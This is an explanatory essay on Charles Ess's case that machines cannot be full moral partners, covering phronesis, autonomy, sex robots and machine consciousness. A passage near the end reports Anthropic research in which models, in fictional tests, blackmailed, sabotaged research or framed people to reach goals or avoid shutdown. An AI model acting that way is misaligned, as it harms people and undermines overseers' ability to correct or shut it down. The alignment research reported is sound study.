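# Charles Ess on why machines cannot be full moral partners

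## What does Ess claim, and which ideas does he build on?

Charles Ess, a philosopher and professor emeritus at the University of Oslo, works on digital media ethics, the study of the moral questions that computers, phones and robots raise for their users. His university profile lists classical Greek among the languages he studied and a 1983 doctorate on Kant. This background shows in his writing about machines, where his account of judgment comes largely from Aristotle and his account of freedom from Kant.

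Ess argues that a machine can behave like a moral partner (someone with whom one can share trust, love or responsibility) without being one. Parts of the argument appear across many texts, but his 2016 conference abstract *Phronēsis, Love, and "Complete Sex"* condenses it into a single paragraph, with sex robots as the test case. The general argument is as follows.

1. A full moral partner needs phronesis (practical wisdom, the capacity to judge what is right in a particular situation and to correct oneself by experience), genuine feeling, and autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by principles one gives oneself.
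2. Computation supplies none of these.
3. So a machine can only imitate a moral partner.
4. People who lean on the imitation lose virtues of their own, phronesis among them.

Ess calls the missing capacities "computationally intractable", meaning that computational techniques cannot reproduce them. Computer scientists use the phrase for problems that take too long to solve. Ess makes the claim without qualification in the 2016 abstract, but in *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies* (2020) he wrote that phronesis is "(likely) not computationally tractable". He used the same reasoning there to argue that people can rely on machines but not trust them.

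The conclusion that machines only imitate follows if partnership requires even one of the three capacities and machines lack it. A critic therefore has to show that machines have all three or deny that partnership needs them. The second option looks easier because the standard is demanding. Ess himself says that his conditions "set a very high bar" for trust between people, and plenty of ordinary friendships might not meet them.

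The claim that people lose their virtues may not depend on the claim about computation. Writing about students who have ChatGPT compose their essays, Ess (2025) recalls Kierkegaard's schoolboys, who think they are cheating their teacher when they copy the answers from the back of the book. The answers are presumably correct, but the boys lose out because they never worked them through. A machine with perfect practical wisdom could weaken its users in the same way, and so could a wise but overprotective relative. Step 4 does require that virtues fade, or never form, without practice, and that people will hand that practice over to machines.

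### Practical wisdom

Ess starts from virtue ethics, which asks what sort of person one must become to live well. He defines a virtue as a capacity that one must practise to exercise it well. He groups patience, care and courage with singing, knitting and diagnosing an illness, and he thinks that practising them brings *eudaimonia*, Greek for the contentment of a life that goes well. Ess takes the idea that virtues need practice from Aristotle, who remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just and brave by doing just and brave things, as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre.

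Phronesis has a special place because the other virtues need it for direction. Generosity, for instance, requires some sense of whom to help and how much. In Book VI, Aristotle distinguishes phronesis, which concerns what a person can change by acting, from theoretical knowledge, which concerns things that cannot be otherwise. People prove what the angles of a triangle add up to; they don't deliberate about it. Technical skill also deals with changeable things, but it aims at a separate product, such as a house, which a buyer can judge without asking about the builder's character. With a good action, acting well is itself the goal. Aristotle also uses deliberate mistakes to distinguish skill from phronesis. A craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who cannot help it, whereas a person who does wrong on purpose is worse than one who does it by accident.

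Aristotle also explains why phronesis, or practical wisdom, comes late. Young people can excel at geometry because a bright student can grasp abstractions quickly, but nobody credits them with phronesis because it requires knowledge of particulars, which takes years to learn. For example, someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will make nobody healthy. Someone who simply knows that chicken is good for you will do better. In *Digital Media Ethics*, Ess (2017) keeps this requirement of long experience and adds that phronesis is partly tacit, carried in the body and hard to put into words. The Danish philosopher Anne Gerdes, on whom Ess draws, likewise describes it in *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics* as the situated knowledge that people need to act morally in the circumstances they face.

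John Sullins, another philosopher whom Ess often cites, calls phronesis a skill in *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, and Ess's comparison with knitting also suggests that it is one. But machines acquire skills, some of them through something much like practice. If phronesis were only a skill, it would be hard to see why a machine could not have it in principle. Ess therefore needs Aristotle's fuller account, which distinguishes phronesis from cleverness, the ability to achieve any goal, good or bad. Phronesis requires a good goal, and people come to want good things through the training of their feelings and desires, so nobody can be practically wise without also being good. Because judgment on this account presupposes caring about the right things, Ess can treat phronesis and genuine feeling as inseparable.

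### The steersman and Antigone

Ess illustrates phronesis with two figures from Greek literature. One is the steersman in Plato's *Republic*, who knows what his art can and cannot do and can correct his own mistakes. Ess treats the steersman, *kybernetes* in Greek, as a model of how people learn from errors in ethical judgment. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, after the same Greek word.

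The image of the pilot is weaker than Ess suggests. In Plato's passage, Glaucon describes the perfectly unjust man, who should plan his crimes as competently as a good pilot steers or a good doctor treats patients. So the pilot there stands for what Aristotle calls cleverness, which doesn't require a good aim. Wiener's machines can also correct a course, as when an autopilot detects that the ship has drifted and turns the rudder. If anything separates phronesis from a control system, it must be the judgment about where the ship should go and what counts as drifting.

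The example of Antigone supplies some of what the pilot example lacks. In Sophocles' play, her two brothers have killed each other in a war for Thebes. Creon, the new ruler, buries one with honours and forbids anyone, on pain of death, to bury the other, Polynices, who attacked the city. Antigone owes obedience to the ruler of her city, but she also owes her brother a burial, both as his sister and under the law of the gods. Both duties are general, and neither includes a rule for when they conflict. Her sister Ismene knows the same facts, feels both duties too, and concludes that they must obey Creon.

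The sisters, then, differ in how they judge this case. They must decide whether a ruler's decree extends to the dead, whether anyone else will bury Polynices if they do not, and whether a life on these terms is worth keeping. Antigone judges that the decree has no authority here, buries her brother and dies for it. Ess assigns this kind of judgment to phronesis. When the usual rules conflict, a person using phronesis starts with the details of the situation and works out which norms apply and how much weight each should have. Ess borrows Kant's term "reflective" judgment for this reasoning, which starts from the case and looks for the rule, whereas "determinative" judgment applies a given rule to the case.

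Ess also reads the scene as the root of a Western tradition of civil disobedience. He considers phronesis central to the abolition of slavery and the struggle for women's rights, in which people had to judge that the prevailing norms were wrong.

Antigone is still an awkward model of phronesis. She has made up her mind before the play begins and never seriously weighs Creon's side. She is also young, and Aristotle thought the young lacked phronesis. Creon is the one who admits a mistake and tries to put it right, though he arrives too late to save her. Ess's idea of phronesis includes both the steersman's self-correction and Antigone's independence, but neither figure shows the two together. The example does establish the narrower point that two people can share the rules and the facts and still have a judgment left to make.

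### Autonomy

The chorus in *Antigone* calls the heroine *autonomos*, living by her own law, partly as a reproach. Kant made the idea central to ethics. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he defines autonomy as the will's capacity to give itself the law it obeys. An autonomous person keeps a promise on a principle that she could will everyone to follow, rather than taking the law from outside by keeping it only from fear of punishment. Ess explains that Kant did not expect chaos if everyone made their own law, because he modelled ethics on mathematics and natural science, where reason seems to reach the same results whoever does the reasoning.

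The duty of respect follows from this capacity. If a person can set her own ends, others wrong her when they treat her merely as a means to theirs. A customer who uses a cashier to buy bread does nothing wrong as long as he also treats the cashier as a person, whereas a slaveholder overrides the enslaved person's capacity to choose ends at all. Ess usually keeps the word "merely", though in 2020 he renders Kant as demanding that we treat people as "ends only", which would forbid even ordinary purchases.

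Engineers use "autonomy" in a different sense from Kant. They call a vehicle or weapon autonomous if it operates without supervision. A program that works unattended for a week has a good deal of autonomy in that sense, but it may have none in Kant's if somebody else set its goals and standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* discusses the effects of autonomy among the issues that AI systems raise as tools, separately from the question of ethics for the systems themselves. Ess marks the difference with the terms "artificial autonomy" and "(quasi-) autonomous systems". Greater independence in the engineers' sense is not by itself evidence against his view.

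Ess rejects the picture of people as isolated atoms, which Kant's self-governing person can seem to fit. He traces this picture back to Hobbes and also finds it in rational choice theory. He adopts relational autonomy, an account that feminist philosophers developed, in which relationships can strengthen a person's self-government as well as limit it. For example, a child learns to think for herself partly from adults who argue with her and take her answers seriously, while an overbearing parent can stunt that ability.

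Some postmodern and posthumanist writers would go further and drop the autonomous self altogether, but Ess resists this for political reasons. In his chapter of Floridi's *The Onlife Manifesto* (2015), he asks what would happen to equality if people understood themselves only through their relationships. His example comes from the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's doctoral thesis on Confucian thought and the Chinese internet, which describes a "small self" with its own interests and a "great self" that serves the community. When the two conflict, the small self must yield, and Ess concludes that equality between individuals, and between women and men, is then lost. A single reading of one tradition cannot show that every relational self leads to hierarchy, but Ess offers it more as a warning about where Western societies could drift. In the abstract for his later keynote, *Virtues, Robots and Good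 Lives*, he welcomes much of the criticism of the modern self but insists on preserving its central elements for the sake of equality, emancipation and the right to disobey.

If other people can help someone become more self-governing, as relational autonomy holds, perhaps a well-designed machine could too, in the way a good book can. Ess's theory is compatible with this, but in his view giving such help would not make the machine itself autonomous.

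### Virtue and duty together

Ess draws on both virtue ethics and duty-based ethics, which textbooks often present as rivals, and says that virtue ethics often reinforces considerations of duty. Each fills a gap in the other. Virtue ethics needs a way to decide which virtues deserve cultivation, since many societies have prized the submission of sons to fathers or of wives to husbands. Ess answers this with the Kantian demand for equal respect, taking as models people whose judgment served equality and emancipation, such as the abolitionists and the suffragists. The duty to respect persons, in turn, is too general to act on by itself. A nurse who knows this duty must still judge whether a frightened patient should hear the diagnosis tonight or tomorrow morning, and knowing the duty will not give her the patience to carry it out.

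Ess also ties phronesis and autonomy together more deeply. He argues that because phronesis does not proceed by deduction or algorithm, it involves a freedom of its own to choose which norms apply in a given case. Kant's autonomous person makes the law, and the practically wise person must also decide which law the case calls for. Ess introduces the consequences with "If I have this right", and the caution is sensible. The link makes his position more unified but less secure, because phronesis and autonomy are no longer separate obstacles for a machine. Anyone who showed that a machine had phronesis would have gone some way towards showing that it had autonomy.

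Ess's combination of Aristotle and Kant departs further from Kant than from Aristotle. Kant wanted the moral law to be independent of feeling and experience, while Ess describes human beings as both rational and affective. Kant also denied that subjects have a right to resist their ruler, so he could not easily have defended Antigone's disobedience. But Ess follows Kant closely in extending the duty of respect to "any other form of rational autonomy", since Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. The Kantian half of Ess's ethics therefore does not exclude machines simply for being machines, and any exclusion rests on what Ess believes computation cannot do.

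## Why does Ess think practical judgment cannot be computed?

In the subtitle of *Phronēsis for Machine Ethics*, Ess (2016) asks whether robots can perform ethical judgments. Across his writings, he gives two reasons for doubting that they can: judging differs in kind from calculating, and human beings learn to judge through their bodies.

### Judgment and calculation

In his chapter for Loh and Loh's *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (2023), Ess writes that AI cannot fully replicate the "processes and capabilities" of phronesis, or practical judgment. A machine might have the capability without the process, judging as well as a wise person but in a very different way, as an aeroplane flies without copying how a bird does it. Ess doesn't say whether the process or the capability matters more to him.

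Ess relies mainly on two computer scientists. One of them, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it. Ess cites his book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). For Weizenbaum, calculation applies a procedure to its input, while judgment draws on having lived a human life. He doubted, for instance, that the programs of his day could recognize a shy young man's longing for love in the question "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?"

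Weizenbaum supports Ess less than the subtitle suggests. He admitted that the dinner example did not prove anything impossible. Given a little context, a present-day chatbot will readily offer the reading he had in mind. He also accepted that computers might reach correct decisions in psychiatry or law. His main objection was that people should not give computers such work, which is different from claiming that computers cannot do it.

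Katharina Zweig's work supports Ess's view more directly. Her book *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* ("An algorithm has no sense of tact", 2019) was published in English as *Awkward Intelligence*. Ess reports that Zweig ties tact, the sense of what suits a social situation, to *Urteilskraft*, the power of judgment, and that she argues from the way engineers build learning systems. People have to make the judgments that depend on context before the calculation starts. For example, somebody has to decide whether a good employee is one who stays for years, sells a lot or gets promoted before a program can rank job applicants.

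*Urteilskraft* is also Kant's word, and his *Critique of Pure Reason* contains an argument that judgment cannot be fully reduced to rules. A rule does not determine which cases it applies to. If a second rule determines that, someone must still judge when the second rule applies, and so on without end, unless at some point a person simply sees that the case fits. Kant remarks that a doctor may know many excellent rules and still make mistakes in applying them.

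The argument shows that nobody can judge only by consulting rules, but it doesn't rule out judgment arising from a mechanism that obeys rules. A wise person's neurons follow the laws of chemistry, though the person doesn't consult those laws to make a judgment. A trained neural network runs on arithmetic, but nobody has written into it a rule for when a remark is tactless. Ess needs a further premise to show that judgment is not computable, and the obvious candidate is one about the body.

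### The body and the expert

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, spent decades arguing that AI researchers had misunderstood human skill. In *What's Lacking in Online Learning*, Ward (2018) sets out Dreyfus's five-stage account of how adults acquire a skill.

1. A novice driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner has looser maxims, such as changing gear when the engine sounds like *this*.
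3. A competent driver notices so much that the maxims conflict. The engine suggests changing gear and the ice on the road suggests not. No rule tells her which to heed, so she has to choose, and the outcome is then her own doing.
4. A proficient driver sees at once what matters in the situation, though she still has to work out what to do.
5. An expert sees what to do as well, and does it.

A learner needs emotional involvement to move from the third stage, competence, to the fourth. Brooding over her mistakes and rejoicing in her successes can change how she sees situations. Dreyfus thought that this involvement required the physical presence of teachers and classmates.

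In a 2003 article on distance education, Ess used these stages to ask whether virtue can be taught online. If phronesis is something like expertise in living, Dreyfus's account implies that a student who learns only through a screen would stop progressing before reaching it. Ward names Ess among the writers who share this worry.

Ward accepts most of Dreyfus's account of learning but rejects his pessimism about online courses. Learning may well depend on bodies, emotions and other people, but Ward sees no reason why online courses must lack them. A student on a video call can still blush after giving a bad answer. Ward wants teachers to design courses around these needs instead of giving up on the medium. Dreyfus declared in 2008 that distance learning had failed, but it later grew considerably.

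This objection does less harm to Ess's case against machines, because the remote student has a body and a language model does not. But the case against machines also requires that nothing could have human expertise without acquiring it as humans do, and Dreyfus's description of how people become experts does not establish that. Chess, one of his favourite examples, counts against it. He expected classical programs to play competently at best, yet they beat the world champion without having a body or feeling remorse over lost games. Ethics is harder than chess in at least one respect, since no rulebook defines what counts as winning, but the example shows that expert performance does not always require learning the way humans do.

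Dreyfus's work also gives only limited support to a follower of Aristotle like Ess. In the lecture *An Adventure in Ethics*, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher (2024) finds three things missing from Dreyfus's version of phronesis. Dreyfus thought reflection disrupts an expert, so he left little room for deliberation. He mentioned apprenticeship without explaining how people learn from one another. He also had no account of the good, and on a panel in Oslo he seemed to Gallagher not to recognise Aristotle's distinction between phronesis and mere cleverness. Ess needs that distinction, so he can at most take from Dreyfus an account of how the body acquires skill. Restoring deliberation also creates a problem for Ess, because people deliberate largely in words, which language models handle best.

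Ess made the point about the body more generally in his commentary in the Onlife volume. He warned readers not to be misled by talk of a "digitally literate society", because according to phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience) and neuroscience, people are "embodied and thereby analogue creatures". If "analogue" just means continuous, this doesn't prevent judgment from being computed, since a digital recording can approximate a continuous sound as closely as anyone likes. For the argument to work, the body has to contribute something that no approximation would reproduce, and feeling is a better candidate for that than continuity.

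### What survives the move to machine learning

Weizenbaum and Dreyfus criticized programs whose rules people had written by hand. Dreyfus predicted that such programs would succeed only in narrow, artificial domains, and Ward thinks he was right. Ward adds that AI later advanced by moving closer to Dreyfus's account of skill. A language model learns from examples to respond to patterns that its makers cannot spell out, and in this respect it looks more like Dreyfus's expert than his novice.

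Machine learning is good evidence that skill goes beyond explicit rules, but that claim no longer works as an argument against computers in general. The claim about emotional involvement is harder to assess. Training adjusts a model after its errors, but calling that remorse would assume the point in dispute. Machine learning doesn't affect Weizenbaum's moral objection, because he had already granted that the machine might be right.

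Zweig was already writing about learning systems, and her point that people choose the examples and the standard of success still holds. But it shows less than Ess wants, because parents also choose much of what their children learn from, and the children can still develop their own judgment.

### Can a machine be Aristotelian?

Sullins agrees with Ess about what is at stake, holding that social robotics will fail unless designers solve the problem of artificial phronesis, a machine capacity that would function as practical wisdom. He argues that any situation of real consequence comes only once in a lifetime, so no record of past situations is wholly sufficient for working out what to do. That is equally true of people, who also have only their past to rely on. Sullins leaves open the possibility of artificial phronesis, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, who tried to ground phronesis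 in nature. If Dewey succeeded, agents other than human beings might have it. Ess replies in the 2023 chapter that a "datafied" phronesis would still lack the autonomy that underlies practical judgment.

Groff and Symons make the most detailed argument on Ess's side in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue*. They grant for the sake of argument that machine learning could produce the morality of a nice teenager, who wants to do right and has good habits. Habits are regular, so a system might learn them from a large enough set of praiseworthy decisions. But the teenager cannot tell when to set aside a habit or rule.

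In one of their examples, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, then gets the chance to hear the band Primus, which he has wanted to do all his life. They expect a machine to hold rigidly to the promise, as an adolescent might. Their more serious example is the allocation of medical resources, where respect for the individual patient can conflict with fairness to everyone else. A developer could train a system on both principles, but the system would still need a way to decide which prevails in a given case. If that comes from a third set of training examples, the same question arises about the third set.

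This argument repeats Kant's regress and has the same limit. Groff and Symons had in mind systems such as Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow a list of rules and that could not decide between them when they conflicted. A network that has learned from many whole cases, each with competing considerations, need not contain a separate ranking of those considerations that a further ranking must justify. The network may weigh them badly, but the regress does not show that it cannot weigh them.

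Groff and Symons also have a deeper reason, which is that they define phronesis as a power whose exercise no regular sequence, strict or only probable, can describe. That definition rules out machines of the present kind before anyone examines them. Groff and Symons openly accept that anyone who believes in phronesis must then give up the widely held view that causation consists of regular sequences. Readers who want to keep that view could conclude instead that the definition is too strong, since it would rule out the human brain as well.

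Aristotle has also inspired people who want to build such machines. In *The Aristotelian robot* (2024), the engineer Wagner and the philosopher Mendieta consider his virtue ethics the most promising way to develop moral robots. They argue that humans aren't born moral but become so through other people, that feeling comes before reasoning, and that a person builds a moral self by telling a story that she authors. Ess could accept nearly all of this. But a robot that starts from feeling needs feelings, or something that serves as well, so Wagner and Mendieta also face Ess's hardest question, which is whether a machine can have either.

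AI companies have moved in a similar direction. The philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, in *why teach virtue to a robot* (2026), quotes Anthropic's description of the character it wants its model Claude to have. The company hopes Claude will understand its circumstances well enough to construct any rules the company might write, and to act well in situations those rules "might fail to anticipate". This is close to a definition of phronesis. The blog also notes that human virtue ethics, by contrast, usually recommends virtue partly because it helps the virtuous person flourish.

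### From "cannot" to "cannot yet"

Ess called phronesis intractable without qualification in 2016, but his later texts are less firm. In the 2023 chapter, he qualifies the claim with "arguably" in one place and states it flatly in another. In 2025 he is more careful, writing that AI systems, "at least as currently designed and implemented", cannot fully replicate human practical judgment.

The difference affects what would count as evidence. The strong claim covers every possible computer, so it needs an argument from principle and cannot be established by the failures of existing computers. A single machine with practical wisdom would in theory refute it, but Ess could always answer that the machine was only imitating practical wisdom, unless he said beforehand what he would accept. The hardest case for him would be a working simulation of a human brain that judged as well as the original,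 because it would match both the brain's process and its capability.

The weaker claim is much easier to test. We would have good reason to doubt it if a machine handled situations unlike those it had learned from, noticed when a usual rule failed, gave the same verdict when someone reworded the question, and learned from its own mistakes. "Fully" would have to mean "as well as a sensible adult", since people fail such tests too.

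### Evidence from language models

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by a philosopher. They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The result should surprise anyone who expects machines to be tactless, but it is weak evidence of phronesis because advice can impress a reader and still be wrong for the person who asked.

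Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder ran a more thorough test the same year. They put 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. A follow-up found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. The human participants showed no such bias. Practical wisdom should depend on the case, not on how it is phrased, so this supports Ess's weaker claim, at least for models of that generation. It does not support the strong claim, since the researchers traced the biases to the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, so they look like a design fault.

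A model may act differently from how it advises. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on models that, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did serious wrong to reach a goal or avoid shutdown. The three main tests gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did these things 22% of the time on average.

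The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining temptations very similar to those in the test, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned openly about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The team then tried conversations less like the test, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of the test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

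These results count against the view that a machine only repeats habits close to its training examples. What the model learned about advising other people carried over to its own actions, and explaining the reasons for good conduct helped more than showing examples of it. Aristotle would have recognised the difference between doing the right thing and understanding why it is right.

Other details support Ess. The advice conversations worked well only because Claude had revised the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles; without that step the rate was 19%. The standard of good judgment therefore came from the company. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which would be odd if the model had a settled character. The tests also mostly check whether a model avoids plainly wrong acts, and don't present it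 with Antigone's problem, in which the wise course may be to disobey.

The carry-over also has limits. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the imitation temptations, and its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than its successors in situations far from that training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their stated reasons are becoming a poorer guide to how they decide. For now, these limits are the best evidence for Ess's weaker claim, because people most need practical wisdom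 in situations nobody has prepared them for.

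## Why could a robot not be a full partner, even if it behaved like one?

Even if engineers overcame these limits and built a robot that judged well in situations nobody had prepared it for, Ess would deny that it could be a full partner. His main test case is love and sex, where people usually want more from each other than the right behaviour.

Ess argues with an optimist, the roboticist David Levy, author of *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007). Levy predicts that by 2050 robots will be good enough for people to fall in love with them and want to marry them. In *Digital love and sex?*, Ess takes this prediction seriously enough to ask what love between people involves, though he thinks robots much more sophisticated than existing love dolls are probably decades away.

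### Levy's test and Sullins's reply

Sullins (2012), in *Robots, Love, and Sex*, quotes Levy's central argument. Levy sees no good reason to doubt a robot that says "I love you" if the rest of its behaviour fits. He reasons that we believe a robot when it says it feels hot in a room we know to be hot, so we should treat its declarations of love the same way. Sullins compares this to the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if it can hold a conversation as a human would.

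Levy's example of the hot room supports his argument less than he thinks. We can believe a robot's report that the room is hot without believing that the robot feels anything, just as we believe a thermometer. But "I love you" describes only the speaker's state, so there is no outside fact, like the room's temperature, to check it against.

The philosopher Amy Kind partly agrees with Levy. In *Love in the Time of AI*, she thinks that if a machine behaved exactly like a human in love, it would be a kind of bias to deny its love just because it was a machine. But she concludes that love also requires a certain mental state, because a good actor can behave lovingly without loving anyone. Levy might reply that actors give themselves away sooner or later. Even so, loving behaviour is good evidence of love only while love is the best explanation for it. If a company built a robot to say "I love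 you" because customers will pay to hear it, that is another explanation for why the robot says it.

People are also poor judges of love in each other. Sullins cites the psychologists Gilbert and Jones, whose subjects took declarations of love as sincere even when they were made in response to pleading. He infers that designers will find it far easier to make users believe in a robot's love than to build a robot that loves, though he doesn't conclude that robot love is impossible.

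Sullins objects on moral grounds that evolution has left people with psychological weaknesses, such as a readiness to believe in feigned affection, and that exploiting them disrespects human agency. He would allow robots that show moods through their faces and posture but are still plainly machines. He is much more wary of robots that closely imitate humans, and he thinks no robot should lie to its users to manipulate them. He answers the objection that human lovers lie all the time by saying that a common practice isn't necessarily a good one.

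Ess endorses the objection that a robot's declarations of love deceive its user, but this objection can't establish his conclusion by itself. He told Motherboard (2016) that users will know a robot's love is fake because they bought or rented it. Someone who knows that may still feel moved, as people cry at films, but the robot has not deceived him in the ordinary sense. And if a robot really did love its user, its declaration would be true. The objection assumes that the robot feels nothing, and Ess needs a separate argument for that.

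### Ruddick's conditions for complete sex

Ess takes his standard from the philosopher Sara Ruddick, who distinguished "complete sex" from merely good sex in a 1975 essay. He applied her account to robots in "What's Love Got to Do with It?" (2016) and restated it in his chapter for Loh and Loh. On his reading, complete sex has five main conditions, and a robot meets none of them.

1. Self-awareness: each partner is conscious of themselves and of the other. Ess holds that robots have no first-person experience at all.
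2. Genuine emotion: love and care have to be real. Robots can display emotions, and Ess expects the displays to improve, but he regards them as imitations.
3. Embodied desire: each partner feels desire as a living body does. A robot can have warm silicone skin and touch sensors without wanting anything.
4. Mutuality: each partner desires the other and also wants the other to welcome that desire. A robot without desires can do neither.
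5. Equal respect: mutual desire encourages the partners to see each other as free, and so as equals. Ess thinks this takes autonomy on both sides, and a robot has none.

He adds that lovers need phronesis to judge which gestures are welcome and which would be disrespectful.

The five conditions are not independent. Emotion, desire and mutuality, as Ruddick means them, all require consciousness, so a conscious machine might come to meet the first four conditions. The fifth, respect, depends on autonomy. Most of Ess's case therefore rests on two claims, that machines are not conscious and that they are not autonomous.

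Ess says little about why desire needs a living body. *A Semblance of Aliveness* (van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe, 2019) offers a fuller explanation. It uses the enactive theory of mind, which starts from the fact that living things have to keep themselves alive. A cell's membrane separates it from its surroundings but also lets things through, which leaves the cell exposed. Human skin is similar, both physically and socially, so letting someone touch you involves risk. A robot's skin can tear too, but the damage matters only to the robot's owner.

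Van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe also argue that robots have a "restricted expressivity". People communicate through tiny differences in how they reach for something, and through blushes and shivers they can't control, while a robot's expressions are fewer and coarser. This second point is partly about engineering, and it is now dated. They describe social robots as ultimately non-spontaneous, but a robot running a current language model could at least surprise its user in conversation. The point about skin is harder to solve with engineering, because better silicone would not give the robot anything to lose. On the enactive view, a robot would probably have something to lose only if it had to maintain itself as organisms do.

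### Why good sex is still possible

Ruddick knew that human couples seldom meet her conditions. Strong desire can easily lead people to treat each other as mere "meat", and partners often want each other to different degrees. They can have good sex if they still respect each other as persons, and Ess sees nothing wrong with such sex.

Ess thinks robots could offer good sex, for example in therapy or to people whose disabilities make intimate relationships hard to form, provided users understand what the robot lacks. In his 2016 abstract, he limits his warning about lost virtues to people who have *only* robots as sexual partners.

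van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe suggest another possible use. Some autistic people find other people's signals hard to read, which can make sex confusing or even dangerous. A robot gives fewer signals and has no feelings to hurt, so it might be a safer place to begin. This is only a hypothesis, since they knew of no research on how people actually interact with sex robots. They also point out that the possible benefit and the possible harm come from the same features. A partner who demands less of you is easier to be with, and for the same reason you learn less from them.

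Ess's case for permitting sex with robots has a gap, however. Good sex between humans, as he describes it, still involves two autonomous persons who respect each other. A robot can't give that respect and, on his view, doesn't qualify for it, so strictly speaking sex with a robot should not count as good sex either. Ess notices the problem and writes in Loh and Loh that good sex with machines, meaning sex without exploitation, will require "an additional ethical layer", which he looks for in the ethics of care.

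### The argument from autonomy

Ess replies to Sullins that even an artificial phronesis would lack autonomy. The longer argument behind this reply goes roughly like this. Full partners respect each other as equals, which means recognising that the other person sets her own ends and letting that limit what you do. Only a self-governing party can give such respect, because it has to accept the limit as its own principle, or receive it as an equal, because self-government is what is being respected. A robot does not govern itself, so it can neither give this respect nor receive it as an equal.

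A robot could therefore choose the right act every time and still not be a partner. For example, a robot might always stop when its user seems uncomfortable, but it would do so because its designers wanted it to. If they had wanted something else, it would have done that instead. A considerate human lover stops because she accepts that the other person has a say.

Levy's ideal robot desires only to please its user, so it would agree to anything, and the user could learn nothing from its agreement. Levy thinks it would be cruel to keep such a robot from its owner. Sullins replies that a master is still guilty of slavery even if he has built the slave to enjoy its servitude. The example also shows that autonomy matters in Ess's argument separately from real feeling. If Levy's robot really felt love and desire, it would meet most of Ruddick's conditions, and we would have strong reasons not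 to hurt it. But it still could not say no to its user, so the two would not be equals.

Ess's conclusion doesn't depend on how well the robot performs, so he doesn't have to assume that engineers will fail to build a convincing one. The argument also fits how people think about human cases. If a woman found out that someone had brainwashed her husband into being perfect, she could reasonably feel that she had lost a partner, even though he behaved exactly as he had before she found out.

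On this view, good behaviour doesn't show that a machine is autonomous, and Ess doesn't say what would. He seems to think a machine could become autonomous. He told Motherboard that if machines came to approximate autonomy, it would seem that they had rights. So he needs some way to recognise such a machine. Being owned doesn't show that a machine lacks autonomy, since slaveholders owned people who were autonomous. Nor does getting its values from someone else, because children do too. Kant is little help, because he thought that nobody could prove freedom by observation, even their own.

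A more promising criterion is whether the machine can examine the goals it started with, reject some of them for reasons it can defend, and hold itself to the principles it applies to others. Researchers could look for this both in its behaviour and in what produces that behaviour. A refusal that follows from a principle the system applies across many cases would be stronger evidence than one its makers had specifically trained it to make. Like our evidence about other people, this evidence would never be conclusive. If Ess accepted a criterion like this, he could still define partnership independently of performance, but his claim that machines fall short would become testable.

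### Is the premise about consciousness settled?

In Loh and Loh, Ess writes that the "settled position" in AI is that these technologies cannot have first-person awareness. His source is a personal communication from the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, but one expert's message can't establish what a whole field thinks. Ess had also claimed a consensus in the 2016 interview, where he cited an expert group at Stanford whose forecast ran only to 2030.

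Ess also takes the comparison of robots with zombies from Bringsjord. In philosophy, zombies are beings that behave like people but experience nothing. In the later chapter he calls robots "moral zombies", citing the philosopher Carissa Véliz. The comparison makes his claim easy to understand but doesn't support it, since calling a robot a zombie already assumes that it isn't conscious. According to its title, the paper by Bringsjord and colleagues that Ess cites for the comparison is about robots that pass human tests of self-consciousness. A zombie could pass those tests too, so they can't settle for either side whether a robot is conscious.

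Surveys support Ess's view of current machines but not of future ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that AI researchers' median estimate was a 1% chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024. But their estimate rose to 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, so they did not generally consider machine awareness impossible.

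The experts also lack a common theory. Some think that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of, so a computer could in principle have it. Others stress features of living bodies that current AI lacks, which is closer to Ess's view. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that many of the theories behind expert opinion are incompatible. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes one way to assess systems despite this disagreement. Experts rate a system on various indicators of consciousness, and the model calculates a separate probability of consciousness under each of several rival views. The first systems it covered were humans, chickens, the language models of 2024 and Weizenbaum's ELIZA.

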